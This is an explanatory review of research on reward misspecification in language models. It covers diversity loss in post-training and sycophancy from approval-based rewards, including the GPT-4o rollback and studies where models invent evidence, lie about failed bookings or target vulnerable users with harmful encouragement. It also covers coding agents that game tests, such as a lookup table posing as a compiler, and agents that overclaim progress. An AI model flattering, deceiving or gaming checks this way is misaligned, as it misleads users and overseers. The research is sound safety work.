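*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), traces the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The estimate is 1 if all 16 have the same meaning and 16 if they are unrelated. For story prompts, the estimate fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the two finished models, one built for reasoning and the other for direct answers. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories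 to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The reasoning model's stories became more similar in meaning, with the average distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting repeated phrases would have missed this because their wording became much more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences.

The models lost variety at different stages of training. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning model lost 62% of its semantic variety in supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from example answers written by two other models. The direct-answer model started from that narrowed version and trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the loss. Preference training then removed much of what it had regained. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept almost all their variety in stories, but their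 stories were no better than the base model's, according to the judge, because nothing in their training rewarded good stories.

Some of the base model's variety may have come from bad writing. In one set of programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that less than 10% of the lost variety came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from fewer mistakes. They could not separate the two effects for stories, which have no correct answers.

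Other researchers have also found sameness in models other than Olmo. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, for evidence of highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI-written plots used certain story arcs more often than film summaries did.

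However, fine-tuning does not have to reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured the average similarity between two independent model responses to the same prompt, and divided it by the same figure for human responses. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough real responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

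They also prove that the gap in average similarity between people and a model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two. This limit is useful for short survey answers but probably not for stories. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and once the total passes 1, the limit is larger than any possible gap, because the similarity measure only runs from 0 to 1.

These experiments covered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. They did not include stories or preference training. Their findings are compatible with the Olmo results, since a model that faithfully imitates two narrow teachers will be narrow too. A broader set of examples could preserve more variety, but later training that rewards each story separately could still remove it.

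### Evidence from blinded readers

Training on an automatic score can still produce writing that people prefer. Rajendhran and colleagues had two annotators rate 60 texts; neither annotator knew which model had written each one. With ties counted as half a win, the 9-billion-parameter POLARIS model won 67.5% of comparisons with the model it started from (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). Against a Qwen model three times its size, it won 51.2% (41% to 61%).

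The AI judge that supplied the training reward scored POLARIS's improvement higher than the annotators did. It compared stories on 45 other prompts, also crediting models for keeping to the requested length, and rated POLARIS 333 points above its starting model. On a scale like Chatbot Arena's, that corresponds to winning about 87% of comparisons, and POLARIS's lead over the larger Qwen model corresponds to about 68%. The comparison with the human study is rough because the prompts and criteria differed, but it suggests that the improvement was real and that the judge's scores overstated it. The annotators still found the prose heavy and full of jargon in places, despite the criterion against overwrought language.

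The two annotators agreed only modestly, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some disagreement between an automatic scorer and any one reader is unavoidable. The human study was also small. Its even result against the larger model is compatible with readers preferring either model about 60% of the time, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

Readers work well as a held-out evaluation, but their judgments still reflect particular tastes. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also upvote for social reasons.

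A reader who sees only one story per prompt from each model also has little chance of noticing repetition. If all the plots in Olmo's stories were equally common, two random stories on the same prompt would share a plot about 14% of the time before post-training and 38% after. To detect that change, a study would have to show each reader several stories by the same model on the same prompt and ask about the whole set.

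## Social tasks: studies of models rewarded for approval, votes or engagement

People can judge a story by reading it, but when they ask for advice, a flight booking or the answer to a question, they want something beyond the reply itself and often rate it before they know whether it helped. A model trained on their reactions can raise its score by serving them better, but also by changing what they believe or feel, for instance by hiding a mistake or assuring them that they were right in a quarrel. A common example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts justify.

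### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

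OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

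Changes to a reward that are harmless individually can together favor flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.81. The flattering answer scores higher once that share passes one third. Three changes that each raised the share by 10 percentage points would each pass if tested alone, but together they would raise it to 40%, where the flattering answer scores 0.84 and the honest one 0.80.

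OpenAI's automatic tests of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally gave good results. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

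The A/B tests were a weak check because they used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on all of these. The testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they considered whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles as well as how much they liked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), noted that those principles include a whole section against sycophancy.

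The exact cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe a training run without the thumbs-based reward in either of its two accounts. Fortune also reported a hacker's claim that the model's hidden instructions had changed between the update and the rollback in ways that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten those instructions as an emergency fix the night before the rollback, so the changes the hacker found may have been part of that fix. The company now says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

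### Wrong answers that people believe

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used human evaluators and tasks with known answers to measure how far approval diverged from quality. The GPT-4o case doesn't allow this measurement because most conversations with a deployed product have no answer key.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

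Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because in a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
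|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and approval became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that people approve 80% of those. An approved answer then has a 66% chance of being right if people also approve 41% of the wrong answers, but only a 55% chance if they approve 65% of them.

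After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3%, but it was easier to read, and the evaluator could find the mistake.

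The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators might have done better with more time or better tools, but developers who spot-check a model's outputs also work under time limits.

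### Targeting the users who can be fooled

Chatbots often have a good deal of information about their users, whereas Wen's models had none about the person who would judge them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot can use that information. They trained Llama-3-8B, and later larger models, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

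In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model at first gave safe advice in almost every case, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

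Most real users would presumably object to a therapist like that. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, and one that encourages everyone earns it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers earns approval every time. A developer who watched only the average would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and have no reason to worry.

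Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would not have revealed the problem either. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the model's scores did not differ from its scores before this training. The benchmark questions didn't contain the personal details that set off the harmful behaviour.

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people give such ratings. They describe one setting, in which a harmful action improves the user's mood for the rest of the conversation, as unrealistic. The experiment does show that if a small group rewards harmful replies and the model can identify its members, training on approval can produce a model that treats them differently from other users.

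### Sales, votes and engagement

Companies and campaigns can also reward a model for how an audience responds. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated people with 20 different backgrounds, who read two messages and picked the one they preferred. The method that worked best on average trained the models to imitate the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

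The models had been instructed to be truthful, and GPT-4o then checked their messages for false or misleading claims. The table compares each trained model with its original version. The audience gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Audience gain | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
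| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The trained models also used more populist language in the election task and encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often in social media posts.

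The paper's abstract makes some of these changes look larger. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, so this 0.32-point rise could easily be noise. By the same rough calculation, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is about four times what chance would typically produce.

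False claims also can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. If every deceptive pitch won only because of its false claim, those pitches would account for at most 2.6 of the 5.9 points. The rest came from something GPT-4o did not flag, such as clearer writing or vague exaggeration, though the cause could be either. In one of El and Zou's examples, a pitch for a watch case mentioned "high-quality materials", which the product description neither confirmed nor contradicted. Another version said the case was silicone, a made-up detail.

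Real people responded much as the simulated ones had. When asked which product description made them more likely to buy, participants chose the trained Llama model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The study did not measure whether buyers would be satisfied with the product once it arrived.

### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to measure both people's approval of advice about personal conflicts and its effect on them. They first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48 percentage points more often than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer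 in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people compared sycophantic advice, which took the user's side, with advice that didn't. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who got the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. Training on those ratings would have favoured the sycophantic version, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

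Users seem to have trouble recognising this kind of flattery. Stanford, where Cheng works, gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed (Stanford, 2026). The AI replied that these "unconventional" actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship, without ever saying that the user was right.

The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. They therefore show that flattering advice leaves people less willing to repair a conflict than critical advice does, but they can't show whether people would be better off without the AI. They also measured intentions rather than actions, and some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for.

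The comparison with human advice raises another problem, since a stranger on Reddit and a close friend would answer differently. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. It replies to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. The letter, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of rewards based on what users prefer.

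### When approval does track benefit

A good counterargument is that people usually like help because it helps them. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. An experiment by two economists also found that sycophantic advice could still benefit people.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning on each decision, then talked to an AI about some and decided the others alone. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to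 push them further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an AI instructed to be even more supportive. The narrowing effect mostly disappeared, and participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people preferred the more sycophantic AI, but that study compared support with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary support with an exaggerated form of it. The two results are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. Training on approval would then increase sycophancy only to a moderate level.

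Whether moderate sycophancy does harm probably depends on the task. Someone deciding how to invest can use the facts in a reply and ignore the praise. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, much of the harm from bad advice falls on the other person, who cannot rate the reply.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Models are still often sycophantic under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in September 2026, using simulated users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted over five messages. Grok 4.6 gave way or flattered the user least often, in 26% of conversations, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so most often, at 64%. About a third of the failures were severe. Almost all of them came after the model's first reply, so a test that asks a single question would miss most of them.

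These rates are higher than a typical user would see because the researchers deliberately made the scenarios hard. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed one, kept that version. Rates from real use are lower on average but vary by topic. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the two topics that stood out from the rest.

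Some developers have clearly reduced sycophancy between particular versions, but it is hard to say whether rates have fallen across the industry because studies use different scales and definitions. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, according to *RLHF Yes-Men Claims v3* (2026), a set of fact-checking notes. Google's models did not improve steadily in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

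### Remedies

One proposal is to ask users to rate replies later, when they have seen the consequences. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither of its accounts reports results from this plan. Delay should help with false claims that users later discover, such as a travel booking that doesn't exist. It may do less for flattery. Someone advised not to apologise to a friend may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship, and could still be grateful for the advice a year later. Delayed ratings would also be scarcer and harder to trace to a particular reply.

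Another option is to have outsiders rate the replies. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can't adapt its tricks to that person's weaknesses. Outsiders also have less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user. But Wen's evaluators were outsiders, and training still made wrong answers more convincing to them. Outside ratings are therefore more promising against flattery than against mistakes that raters don't have time to find.

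Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

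Pulipaka and colleagues say that no method of preventing sycophancy during training is yet established, and cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data still became sycophantic. Instructions given at the time of use work better, but they can make a model respond worse to users' feelings. When the researchers told models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but in a separate set of conversations its rate of ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings rose from 5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth reduced these rates to 25% and about 1%, respectively, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules. They also advise against using their AI judge as a training reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's ten rules instead of becoming more honest.

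### Effects over months

Simulated users can't show how relying on a chatbot for a year affects someone. They have no jobs or marriages that could suffer, and their responses to manipulation depend on the researchers' prompts. Studies with people measure real reactions, but the conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted about three minutes, and Cheng's participants discussed one conflict once.

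Longer use could make the effects smaller or larger. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, AI advice narrowed differences more among people who used AI at least weekly. Experience might teach users to discount flattery, or people who are good at discounting it might use AI more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because these people were selected for having been harmed, their logs can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm, or whether it caused the harm in these cases. Researchers would need to assign people to more and less sycophantic versions of an assistant for months, then compare their relationships and decisions as well as their ratings.

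## Long tasks: passing the tests compared with finishing the job

AI agents now work for hours or days on a single project, such as a database or a compiler. Developers want software that works as a whole and that other people can maintain, but they may need months of use to find out whether the agent delivered it. They need a score much sooner to train and select agents, so they usually rely on tests that a program can run as soon as the agent stops. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

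Tests that check each part separately can also give a high score to a project that doesn't work. Suppose each feature of a program has an independent 95% chance of working, and the developer writes one test per feature. The average score is 95% whether the program has 20 features or 100, but the chance that every feature works falls from 36% to 0.6%. Features also have to work together. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so a test suite that grows in proportion to the number of features covers a shrinking share of the ways they can interact.

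People could look for these faults by reading the code, but agents can write more code than any developer has time to review. The tests then become the only check, and they show little about the many steps that led to the final version.

### Hidden tests of the whole program

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test scores can mislead on long projects, using 30 programming tasks for coding agents. The reference solutions range from 1,500 lines of code for a program that reads a common data format to 110,000 for the core of an operating system. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that it can run repeatedly. Each visible test checks one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features as a user would.

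In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might combine all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. The gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues tested three agents in about 2,000 runs: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. Two of the three search methods used the visible score to choose which version to keep.

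Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower under all three search methods. Independent faults in single features would not produce a gap that large. If each feature worked 97% of the time, a test combining three of them would still pass 91% of the time. So most of the gap probably came from features that worked alone but not together.

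According to the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body puts the figure at 27 points and specifies that it applies to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The average gap also grew with code size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any one project.

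Sparser tests may explain part of this growth. The short tasks average 5,100 lines of reference code and 53 visible tests, or about 96 lines per test. The long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about 844 lines per test. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and several other gaps hardly changed. The researchers suggest that better tests help when an agent can build the right thing but has had no signal to do so.

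The compiler task produced the clearest exploit. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In one run, Codex put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same run, but the search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

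| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table in place of a compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with features that work only separately | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built with human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

Failures like the database's were much more common than outright exploits like the table, which were rare. The agent that built the database had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the grouping code could not find columns that a join had created. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but this database was unfinished work that passed the visible tests, not an exploit.

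Claude's C Compiler, in the last row, is a separate 186,000-line project that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what Zhao and colleagues describe as continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it on a GCC suite of more than 900 valid programs. It handles valid programs well but also accepts invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The reported figures imply that it failed more than 40 of the 61 held-out tests with invalid programs. The overall gap of 14.5 points may be an underestimate, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same GCC suite the developers used.

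Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team, in the paper's appendix, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of programs that ran faster in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up the training of a whole model. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

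### Code that maintainers would not accept

Held-out tests can't measure whether code is readable or well documented. In open-source projects, maintainers judge these qualities when they decide which changes to merge.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge.

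Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each on average, so the agent had probably done much of the work. Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time.

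A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores each solution with tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

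METR used this figure to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR divided that rate by 68% and reported a score of 50%. Even after the correction, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The corrected scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

The maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many solutions that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

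METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

The models may be able to write acceptable code despite these rejections. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. However, the comparison favoured AI in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

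### Agents that judge their own progress

Many long jobs have no tests, so the agent itself judges whether it has made progress, and its judgment serves as the metric. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, July 2026) tested how reliable such judgments are. An agent edited a website to persuade more visitors to sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text.

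Each run had six rounds, and after every round an evaluator decided whether to keep the agent's change. In some runs, the agent's own claim was enough. In others, a stronger model read the site's files, the change and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject changes that lacked evidence. In the rest, the simulator accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. Park and Choi ran each version three times, for 54 rounds in total.

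The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes brought no gain or a loss.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 6 of 6 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 3 of 6 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator | 2.7 of 6 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The 0% follows from the simulator's rule and is not a finding. The losses in the other two rows are more informative. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdicts, the agent recorded six changes in a row as improvements. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, mainly by adding a clear sign-up button and removing steps. The next three added conventional marketing features, such as a customer testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91.

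Judging from the percentages, the stronger model accepted five of the eight helpful changes it saw and four of the ten harmful ones. An evaluator that accepted nine of these 18 changes at random would do at least that well about a third of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reading the files helped the stronger model, and it is too small to measure how much worse such a judge usually is than the simulator.

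Park and Choi argue that the judge failed because it lacked information, not ability. They tested this on a second task, where success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. When changes were accepted based on the agent's own claims, half of them still brought no gain.

The first task was hard for the judge partly because the researchers chose how the simulator weighted the four properties, and the judge had no way to find out the weights. Real websites pose a similar problem. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the result or made it worse.

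An external check can be a flawed metric too. When the agent removed an email verification step, the simulator counted more sign-ups and scored the change as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and the owner of a real website would probably have agreed.

The idea for the study came from a real web service, where an agent ran for 61 rounds over six weeks and had to produce new analysis in each. It approved all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After an outside check for real results was introduced, the agent switched from writing analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case with no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

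Asking an agent to look for reward hacking in its own work has also had mixed results. In their earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their work each time the score improved. The share of optimisations that raised the score without a real gain fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

### Whether the gap is closing

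Models have become much better at long tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. But Newsroom America reported that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, so it is unclear how far the gains carry over to work that a program can't grade.

Progress is also getting harder to measure. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs to measure how long skilled people take on each task, which is expensive when tasks last days. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For a model that succeeds half the time, this reduces the standard error of its success rate on those tasks from about 13 percentage points to 9, which is still large.

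The human times are also uncertain, because few or no people succeeded at some tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

Equal proportional increases in a time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

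This evidence doesn't show whether the gap between test scores and finished work is growing, shrinking or constant. In METR's study of maintainers, the corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study includes no models from 2026.

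Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between passing tests and finishing the job is growing. He compares estimates based on METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But the estimates are partly extrapolated, and the tasks differ as well as the scoring methods, so we can't tell from the ratios how much of the difference comes from automatic scoring.

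On the same set of SpecBench tasks, the gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, though no model's gap reached zero, and it was larger for longer tasks. If both patterns hold, test scores will become more reliable for projects of a given size as models improve, but the gap will widen again when developers give models bigger projects. This prediction is an inference from models tested at about the same time. To confirm it, researchers would need to give successive models the same long tasks and score the results with both tests and expert review.

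### What expert review can show

Expert reviewers can find faults that no test covers, but their verdicts vary. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about minor fixes. Standards may have changed since the merge, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study could not measure how often two maintainers would disagree about the same code.

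The size of the gap is uncertain because the acceptance rate is based on only 47 human-written changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a model that METR scores at 50% could have a true score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The correction adjusts for good changes that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad changes they wrongly accept. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the same model's true score would be about 41%.

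Reviewers also see the code at only one point in time, so they can't know how much work it will take to maintain. The human-written solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read closely. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading all of Claude's C Compiler would take about 465 hours. Reading a sample would be quicker but might not reveal that the compiler accepts invalid programs, because the problem is missing checks. To find it, a reviewer would have to think of giving the compiler an invalid program.

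## Training experiments on what models learn from metrics they can game

When an agent stores the answers to a compiler test instead of writing a compiler, one project fails. Rewarding a model for such tricks could do much wider damage if it also changed how the model behaves on other work. Researchers have tested this by training models on metrics they knew to be flawed and then evaluating them on different tasks.

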